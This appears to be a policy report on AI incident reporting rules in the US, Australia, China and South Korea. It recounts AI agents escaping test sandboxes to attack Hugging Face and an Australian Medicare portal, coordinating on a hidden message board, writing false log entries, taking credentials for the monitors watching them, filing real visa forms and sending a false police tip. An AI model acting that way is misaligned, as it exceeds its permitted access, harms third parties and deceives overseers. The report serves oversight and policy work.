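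The developer would still choose and pay its assessor. The bill tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest with independence rules, and an organisation can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But the organisation would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so the main deterrent against careless assessments would have to be the threat of losing its licence.

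Continuous assessment might begin 18 months after the bill became law, or much later if few organisations applied for licences. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing the first licence, and very large developers would then have a year to hire a licensed organisation.

### The power to stop a model

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could start with a provisional order. If a developer received one on 1 March, the process would run like this:

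| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 10 April | The Secretary decides on the application |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 14 July | A final order issued on 15 April lapses, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

The government must show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. Before a final order, the courts can intervene only on constitutional grounds. Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful. Orders normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. OpenAI needed such a rule in July, when it found that its first shutdown had missed another version in the internal model's family.

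It is doubtful whether the July escape would have justified an order. The Secretary would have had to find a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Hundreds of agents cooperating in a cyberattack might well pose such a risk, but the damage at Hugging Face was far below those thresholds.

Incident reports are also poorly connected to this power. A licensed assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have such assessors. If a smaller company reported that it had lost control of a model, the Under Secretary would only have to review the report.

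The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised or political shutdowns. But if the Commerce Department were slow or mistaken, no other agency could act on the same grounds.

### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Section 9 would preempt state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors expect it to displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois, though California could argue that a law in force since January 2026 is not "new". States would keep their general laws and their rules on consumer protection, children's safety and their own purchases of AI.

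The case for preemption is that a single escape would require several reports. From January 2027, a developer with an incident that meets the states' definition will have to notify California within 15 days and New York and Illinois within 72 hours, each through a different office. The three states' definitions match today, but AB 1, the bill to rewrite California's law, would change California's. During an incident, a company should spend its time on containment rather than on comparing statutes. A single federal office could also combine the reports with intelligence that state officials are not allowed to see.

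Opponents can point out that the states acted while Congress did not, and that states can correct their mistakes faster. A proposal to rewrite California's reporting rules appeared within five months of the escape. Under Section 9, California could not adopt such a proposal, and developers would have to follow the rules Congress wrote in 2026 until Congress amended them.

Two drafting problems strengthen this objection, though Congress could fix each with a sentence. First, Section 9 has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting channel. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the state duties could end that day and the federal channel might not open until 28 August. A developer whose model escaped in May might have nobody to report to. Second, nothing ties preemption to the federal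 duties. If companies persuaded a court that some of the federal publication rules violate their freedom of speech, the state rules would not come back into force.

On incident reporting alone, the exchange would be good once those sentences were in place. The federal rule covers more events than the state laws, has a shorter deadline than California's, and carries much higher penalties. But if the federal definition later proved too narrow, no state could try a better one. Letting states require more than the federal minimum would be a compromise, but it would bring back the duplication that developers complain about.

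The bill would also preempt less state law than the dispute suggests. It would stop a state from requiring a report on a safety measure but does not clearly stop it from requiring the measure itself. The safety standards and emergency power to shut models down that Governor Newsom's advisers want for California might therefore survive. The bill would probably preempt AB 1's provisions for outside evaluators and its new reporting rules.

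The FRONTIER Act and Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act will both lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### The White House and Anthropic's disclosures

While the bills were pending, the White House dealt directly with the companies. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that in August it announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but chose not to publish it. Outsiders could not tell what the framework required of companies. In September the White House reached an accord with AI companies that relies on layers of controls and audits.

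On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a series of unintended actions by its models. The best known are 20 incomplete visa applications that a model filed on a live State Department website. It filed one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department said the model had not compromised its systems, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

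The gap between May and August is a good argument for reporting harmless events. The single incomplete form showed that the test environment could reach a government website, but a rule based on harm would not require anyone to report it because it did no damage. If anyone had noticed the connection in May and closed it, the model could not have filed the other 19 forms.

In the second case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and reported it to the police in October.

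Both incidents that led the White House to demand reports might have gone unreported under the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill. The bill covers only models above 10^26 operations, and Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, may fall below that threshold. In the visa form case, Anthropic could argue that the model carried out its assigned task in the wrong place and that nobody lost control of it.

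### A demand without a statute

President Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Five days later, it responded to Anthropic's disclosures by telling AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm quickly. It also required them to cooperate with law enforcement and called the requirement "not optional", according to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, saw this as a more active stance by the administration.

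The word "mandate" overstates the task force's demand. A White House task force cannot impose a legal duty on private companies without a statute, and Congress has not passed one for AI incidents. The task force also stated no penalty. A developer that ignored the demand would risk angering the administration and perhaps losing government contracts, but a court would have no obvious basis for a fine.

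The demand still has some legal effect on companies that comply, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime even when the report is voluntary. This may give cautious lawyers a reason to advise a short report or none at all.

A company told to disclose incidents "immediately" can do so only after noticing them, so the 72 days that Anthropic took to detect the police tip would not have counted against it. The task force had no definition of an incident comparable to those in the state laws. It seems to have meant the term broadly, since Hoefer says its interests included breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to prompt a model into bypassing its safeguards.

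According to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. The FRONTIER Act would give this job to the Commerce Department. A defence official may be better placed to respond to a large cyberattack, but companies might be more reluctant to describe their failures in detail to a department that also buys their products.

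### The October guidance

The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity advice on test environments. It followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped such environments and entered real systems. Many researchers at these companies told reporters there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

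NIST, NSA and CISA arrange ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
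| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

#### Control incidents, near misses and cybersecurity incidents

The guidance centers on control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. These limits may be "explicit or implicit", so an agent that files real visa applications can breach them even if nobody told it not to. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

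Companies already have procedures for cybersecurity incidents, which federal law defines as events that endanger information or computer systems, or that break the law or security policies. The agencies separate the two by the AI system's role. It is the source of a control incident, whereas information or a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
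|---|---|---|
| Agents leave their sandbox and break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| A model files visa applications on a live website | Probably | Arguable, since it broke into nothing but may have violated the site's rules |
| An agent moves money without authorisation | Yes, if nobody directed it | Not necessarily |
| Instructions hidden in a web page make an agent leak passwords | Not primarily | Yes |
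| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes |
| An agent finds a hole in its sandbox, and staff close it before any agent uses it | Near miss | Arguable |

The distinction between a security fault and a control incident matters because a security team looks for intruders. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders treated the compromise of an internal service as a security fault. If they had classed it as a control incident, they would have had to ask why the agents were compromising the service and whether the agents would do it again after the vulnerability was fixed.

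The definition's weak point is the word "significant". The agencies leave severity scores to future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria, so two companies could classify the same event differently. This is tolerable in voluntary guidance, but a law that copied the definition would need a common severity scale, or companies would again choose the mildest label.

#### Preparing for an agent that looks for a way out

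The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, limiting its network connections to a list of approved addresses, and routing that traffic through a monitored gateway. They also recommend that agents communicate only through intended channels and that developers, where possible, discard infrastructure after one use, which would prevent an improvised message board like the one at OpenAI from lasting beyond a single run.

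Developers should also map the places where an agent could leave notes or copies of itself, paying particular attention to any channel that would let it copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. Organisations should rehearse their incident response and be able to receive reports from outsiders whose systems an agent has entered.

Deciding who should monitor the agents is harder. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to do it, because there is too much data for people to review. According to Johnson, the guidance warns against depending on AI monitors alone. Both concerns are reasonable, since people can't read millions of pages of transcripts and an AI monitor may share the blind spots of the model it watches. Experts consulted by Johnson's publication favour combining human oversight, technical controls and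 AI systems. The technical controls matter most when the other two fail, since blocking a network connection stops an agent from using it even if nobody notices the attempt.

#### Logs, evidence and root causes

After an incident, the agencies expect a developer to preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Hoefer adds that the agencies ask for tamper-resistant logs.

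Logs have to resist tampering by the agents as well as by staff. If an agent can edit its own transcript, the log should be stored where the agent cannot reach it. Entries can also be false from the start, as some of OpenAI's were, so investigators need a separate record, such as the gateway's list of connections. The advice to check and protect the monitors also applies, because in July the agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the tool that had flagged them.

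Root-cause analysis means asking why repeatedly until the answer is something the developer can change. In the visa case, the immediate cause was a practice page that failed to load. The model then looked for the form elsewhere, which it could do because the test environment was connected to the live internet. It could still do so in August because nobody had acted on the application it filed in May. A developer that only repaired the practice page would leave the connection open for the next test. Limiting the connection would also prevent failures unrelated to visa forms.

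#### When testing may resume

Under the guidance, a developer should verify and strengthen containment before agents start again. Senior executives should help decide whether to pause or restart a project, but only after staff have told them about the risks. When OpenAI resumed its hacking test on 7 July, the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board.

A company may run thousands of tests and no chief executive can approve each restart, so the rule makes most sense for severe incidents. That again requires the severity scale that the agencies have yet to write. Executive involvement also makes it easier to establish afterwards who knew what, which was the main gap in the evidence about OpenAI's missed warnings.

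The agencies encourage developers to let independent external auditors examine their controls and monitoring. Critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established incident-response firms. Those firms know more about intrusions and preserving evidence. But the most important finding about the July attack was the agents' motive, which came from reading the agents' reasoning. That is closer to METR's and Redwood's usual work, so a good investigation would probably need both kinds of organisation.

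The guidance also opens channels for sharing information with the three agencies about incidents and near misses. Together with Michael's process, this gives a developer several possible federal contacts for the same event but no legal duty to use any of them. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents for more than 400 people in May, two months before the escape. The workshop report, announced on 2 November in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), proposes updated guidelines for incident response. NIST also wants to work on evidence collection and on how responsibilities are divided among developers, deployers and users.

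### The FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, already had the power to subpoena companies. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

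A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence, and a court can enforce it. The FTC can subpoena internal messages as well as transcripts without showing that an event was a critical safety incident. It could learn what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, which no reporting law has yet revealed. But it is investigating whether companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, so it may have little interest in an escape that doesn't contradict anything a company told its customers. The FTC also has to know about an event before it can ask for evidence, and by then a company that has received no subpoena may have deleted the logs.

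## Australia after the Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government found out in September, when OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Australian law does not seem to have required OpenAI to notify the government, and in November the government promised a law that would require such notice.

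### The breach and the email

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

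OpenAI noticed only when it searched old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the dates:

| Date (2026, Canberra time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
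| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Security staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 14 September | After a weekend, staff start to check whether the flaw is real, and their chief alerts other technology executives | 87 |
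| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |

Nobody seems to have known about the breach for up to 54 days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before telling anyone in the government, and its message took nine more days to reach senior leaders. Using a public inbox caused much less delay than OpenAI's own wait, but it affected how staff handled the message. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia responded as an agency normally would, by testing whether the flaw existed and repairing it. But OpenAI also disclosed in the email that one of its models had already used the flaw, which should have prompted someone to alert the rest of the government on the first day.

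The email may also have been wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence the model had accessed any, but Stanciuc reports that the model took login credentials. If Stanciuc is right, Services Australia needed a correction as well as a first notice.

OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the Victorian health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI told the health department on 10 September, the crime bureau on 18 September and the institute on 24 September, six weeks after its security team had documented the Medicare breach. It said the agents took no records about individual patients or crimes.

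### OpenAI's apology and its promises

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon said the company had waited to contact anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

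OpenAI has promised to:

- notify affected organisations immediately and update them regularly
- use channels that reach several parts of a government
- search its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches
- monitor new models more closely during training
- set up a task force of Australian experts from outside the company, which should propose better reporting rules by the end of 2026

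Immediate notification would have eliminated the 29 days that OpenAI waited, but not the 54 days before it noticed the breach. The promised search of old tests addresses that earlier delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models go through about 50 petabytes of data. By early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search, and a law that required only reports would not oblige it to do one.

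Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, also testified. He said the company had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none, and that it would have reported one "within a matter of days or sooner". At the time, Anthropic had known for about a week that one of its models had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and it had not yet told them. The tip was not a break-in, so Orr's statement may still be accurate, but the delay is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

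### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the incident with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (which handles signals intelligence and cyber security), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Services Australia thus helped to examine its own handling of the email, so the findings about the government deserve some caution. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, released on 24 September, called for recommendations on reporting duties, thresholds and channels, and on whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient.

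On 10 November the government published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, has since come out. It calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but describes the company's later cooperation as constructive. It calls for prompt, detailed reports because developers know most about how their models behave but have a market incentive to move fast.

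The reviewers also faulted the government. Its procedures work for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its policy implications early on. If OpenAI had emailed in August, officials would probably have been just as confused.

The first two of the 18 recommendations are that the government exchange information and staff with AI companies, and encourage them to do research and training in Australia to give the government more leverage over them. Australia can more easily enforce a fine against a company with staff and data centres in the country, but a government that wants the investment may hesitate to impose one.

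Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Including misaligned, or unintended, behaviour matters because a rule limited to successful break-ins would miss cases like the one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where agents tried to get around access controls just before the Medicare breach but seem to have downloaded only public data.

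Taken literally, though, "misaligned behaviour" would also include an agent deleting the wrong file during a test. Developers would have to file a huge number of reports unless the law set a severity threshold. The recommendation does not specify a threshold, a deadline or a recipient for the reports. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery, as in New York's law, would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 15 August.

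### What the government accepted and what it promised

Albanese said on 10 November that the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Accepting recommendation 3 commits the government only to considering a reporting duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the proposals contain no reporting rule or start date.

Ministers also promised a law the same day, which Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports separately from the review. Albanese said the law will create a regulator and apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies will have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, allow independent evaluation of their models, and maintain security controls throughout development and use. The regulator will be able to enforce "significant penalties". White's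 *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that companies would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

Headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) present the promise and the recommendation as one decision, so many readers will have missed the difference. The promise is firmer than the recommendation but may be narrower. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a duty to report cybersecurity incidents. If the bill follows that wording, it could leave out misaligned behaviour that involves no security breach, such as the false police tip in Philadelphia.

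The promise was also a change in policy. In April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) described established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. In July, before anyone in the government knew of the breach, ministers announced national AI Standards. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) emphasised what these would do for artists and data centres. The new safety duties will now be part of those standards.

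### A crime of failing to prevent harm

The reviewers also recommended that the government consider changing criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that engages in harmful conduct and do not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Another is to make "egregious regulatory non-compliance" a crime, which could include hiding an incident once a reporting duty exists.

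The first option addresses a gap in hacking laws, which usually depend on what a person knew or intended. OpenAI says the breach was an accident, and nobody has suggested that its staff told the agent to break in. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution anyway. On 10 November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

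It is doubtful whether the new offence would have covered the Medicare breach. Albanese called the direct consequences minor, so a court might not find enough harm. The prosecution would have a better case that OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps. OpenAI had let a model without its usual safeguards do research on the internet, and about three weeks earlier, in late May, some of its staff had seen other agents ignore their limits.

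The offence could also discourage companies from reporting frankly, since their reports might become evidence against them. The government could reduce this problem by barring prosecutors from using the report but letting them demand the agent's transcript.

### What existing law required

Australia already had several reporting duties. Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* summarises the Cyber Security Act 2024, under which businesses must report ransom payments to hackers. According to the Australian Industry Group's *Mandatory ransomware payment reporting* (2025), this applies to businesses with a yearly turnover of at least A$3 million. Under the Privacy Act, organisations must assess a suspected data breach within 30 days and report a serious one as soon as practicable, as the law firm JWS (2024) explains. None of this fits the Medicare breach:

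| Duty | What triggers a report | Why it did not apply to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security Act | A ransom payment; report within 72 hours | Nobody demanded or paid a ransom |
| Privacy Act | A serious breach of personal data that the organisation holds | Services Australia held the data, and OpenAI found no access to personal information |
| Critical infrastructure rules | A cyber incident that affects the operator's own systems | OpenAI did not operate the portal |

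These laws rely on the victim to report a breach, but Services Australia could not report this one because it had not noticed the agent. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A reporting duty on developers would therefore cover breaches that victims have not noticed, which stricter rules for government agencies and other potential victims could not.

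The Cyber Security Act offers a model for protecting those who report. It limits how officials may share and use what a company tells the National Cyber Security Coordinator after an incident. The Act also created a Cyber Incident Review Board to examine some incidents afterwards, but for the Medicare breach the government relied on a review by its own departments.

### Objections to another duty

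With OpenAI and Anthropic both in favour, the main objections come from earlier debates about cyber reporting. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Australia's 2024 cyber security reforms* (2024) argued that the ransom rule added another notification to an already complex system, that the government was asking for more detail than it needed to understand the threat, and that the limits on using reports were only "partial shields". The last objection matters more now that ministers are considering new crimes.

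Reporting also takes up scarce specialists' time. The blogger geomastery, in *A harder target*, cites a review in which the Department of Home Affairs conceded that compliance reports divert cyber staff from improving security and responding to incidents. That is a serious problem for a small water company, but a weak argument for exempting a frontier developer, particularly one that spends half a million dollars a day looking for incidents.

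The strain on the government may be greater. Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw that OpenAI had described, and early notices with partial information will take longer to check. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could test models and investigate serious incidents. A single office that receives every report would help, because its staff would at least recognise an AI incident. The AI Safety Institute is due to test the models, but ministers have not yet said who would investigate incidents.

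The promised law covers companies "operating in Australia". OpenAI sells its products there, but an agent from a foreign laboratory with no Australian business could do the same damage, and the regulator would have little power over that laboratory.

### No bill yet

The government has not published a bill. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported on 25 September that new laws from 2027 might include mandatory breach reports. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects the legislation in early 2027, although the article's headline implies that the duties are already law. Ministers have not specified the size of the penalties, the reporting deadline or what counts as an incident.

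The ransom rule gives an idea of how long the next steps could take. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Act 2024* (2024) dates from 29 November 2024, and businesses had to start reporting ransom payments six months later, in May 2025. If parliament passed the AI bill by mid-2027 and allowed the same interval, developers would have to start reporting around the end of that year, though setting up a new regulator could take longer.

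OpenAI's task force should propose its own reporting rules before the bill appears, and the review's first recommendation is that the government engage with the task force. OpenAI, whose late report prompted the bill, may therefore influence how much time developers get to report incidents.

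## Reporting and logging rules in China and South Korea

China and South Korea have binding rules that apply to AI services, but neither country requires developers to report a model merely because it misbehaved. China's main reporting duty comes from cybersecurity law and applies when networks or data are damaged. South Korea's AI law requires companies with the largest models to monitor for incidents and manage risks, but not to report each incident.

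### China's network law and its logs

China regulates AI services mostly through general laws. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, applies to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, describes a network as any system of computers that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information. Nearly every company that runs an AI service is therefore a network operator, whether it sells a chatbot or a hiring tool.

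The law (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018) requires operators to monitor their networks and keep the logs for at least six months. The EU sets the same minimum for high-risk systems, but for different records. Chinese operators must keep network logs, such as records of logins, connections and faults, but they don't have to keep the score that a hiring tool gave an applicant or an agent's written reasoning.

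The Chinese duty, however, applies whatever the AI system is for, and it should also cover the network where a developer tests its agents. After an escape like OpenAI's, investigators could check the agents' transcripts against the logs kept under this duty.

The police have enforced the duty from the start. In August 2017, officers in Chongqing warned a data-centre company that had not kept its users' login records.

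### Deadlines counted in hours

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents that took effect on 1 November 2025. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) points out that the main duties were already in the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The measures add severity grades, deadlines and a list of what to report.

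An incident gets the highest grade for which it meets any one threshold. These are some of the thresholds:

| Grade | People whose data leaked | Direct loss | People without essential services | Total outage of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Over 100 million | Over 100 million yuan | Over 10 million | Over 6 hours |
| Major | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan | Over 1 million | Over 1 hour |
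| Relatively major | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | Over 100,000 | Over 10 minutes |

Anything smaller is a "general" incident, and law firms disagree about whether operators must report those. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) concludes that they must. Zhong Lun and Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) conclude that the duty starts with "relatively major" incidents.

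The second reading is more convincing because Article 4 limits the duty to the top three grades (CBL Translations' full translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*). The law firm AnJie Broad found in *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) that the official reporting website also offers only those three grades, but the firm suggests that cautious companies report general incidents too until the CAC clarifies the point.

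Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident, central government bodies have two, and everyone else has four. This last group reports to the provincial office of the CAC, which must pass the more serious reports to Beijing within another hour. Latham & Watkins infers from earlier CAC guidance that the time limit starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident.

An operator can't investigate much in four hours, so the first report may cover only the systems involved, the time and place, the type and grade of the incident, the harm, and the response so far. The operator must later add a preliminary analysis of the cause and leads such as the attacker's route and the vulnerabilities used, and explain how it preserved the scene. The sources differ on the deadline for these additions. CBL Translations gives 24 hours and the official form allows 72, while the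 law firms translate the text of the measures only as "promptly" or "in a timely manner".

The operator must send a final report within 30 days of dealing with the incident, covering the causes, the harm, who was responsible, what the operator has corrected and what it has learned.

The measures set no fines and refer to other laws for penalties. The heaviest, 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue, is in the Personal Information Protection Law and would apply only if the failure also broke that law. An operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none.

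### When the model itself misbehaves

The measures define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and that adversely affects the country, society or the economy. Software defects count as a cause, so an AI agent that deletes a customer database without being told to can cause a reportable incident, even if no hacker is involved.

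A model's misbehaviour does not count as a reportable incident if it harms no network, system or data. The false police tip in Philadelphia would not qualify, since the police website worked normally.

The phrase "business applications" is somewhat ambiguous. If a hiring tool gives everyone over 60 a score of zero, an official might say the fault has harmed a business application. The company could reply that the program kept running and lost no data. Even if the official were right, the fault would probably count as a general incident unless it cost more than 5 million yuan.

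The July escape would have been a borderline case under the Chinese measures. If a Chinese laboratory's agents had broken into another Chinese company and done enough damage, the victim would have had to report the intrusion. The measures do not clearly require a report from the laboratory, whose own network may have been unharmed. The earlier event, in which agents took control of one of the developer's internal services, did harm the developer's own system, but the developer repaired the service within two days, and the damage is unlikely to have cost 5 million yuan.

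Another Chinese rule comes closer to requiring reports of near misses. Regulations on network data, in force since January 2025, require companies to report security defects and other risks in network products or services within 24 hours of discovering them, if the risks threaten national security or the public interest. The risks need not have materialised, according to Latham & Watkins. A sandbox flaw that lets agents attack outside systems might qualify, although a developer could argue that a sandbox it uses only internally is not a "product or service".

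China's rules on generative AI deal with a model's output directly, but only when the content is unlawful. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers unlawful output must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. If a user exploits the service for something illegal, the provider must restrict or suspend that user, keep records and report. Because the measures focus on unlawful content and set no minimum severity, a single banned political statement from a chatbot can trigger a report, while an agent's escape from its sandbox may not. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, which leaves out internal models.

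### Chinese guidance on agents

In September 2026 TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's direction, published guidance that covers such escapes. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores, escaped isolation and broke into real systems, which closely matches the attack on Hugging Face. The framework also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may independently form the intention to attack other systems and, in severe cases, cause widespread cybersecurity incidents without warning. Its principles include better monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

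The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies (陈, 2026, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*). Companies therefore have reason to follow it, but it does not legally require them to report an escape.

Two other Chinese initiatives from 2026 concern agents. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a national standard from June on how agents connect and identify themselves. An ID could help victims trace an escaped agent to its operator, which Hugging Face could not do at first, but only if the agent still carried the ID.

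In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi signed a voluntary pact on AI agents, led by a state research institute. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, ranging from security defences to compatibility between different companies' agents, but none covers incident reporting.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

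South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act regulates three groups of systems: high-performance AI, which is subject to safety duties; high-impact AI, which is used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and loan decisions; and generative AI, which is subject to transparency duties. A system that is both high-performance and high-impact must meet both sets of requirements, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

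The safety duties start at 10^26 training operations, the same threshold as in the US state laws. According to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, the Korean decree applies them only to systems that also use the most advanced AI technology and risk a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. A developer could dispute either of the two added conditions.

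Under Article 32, companies responsible for such systems must:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents
- submit the results of these measures to the science minister

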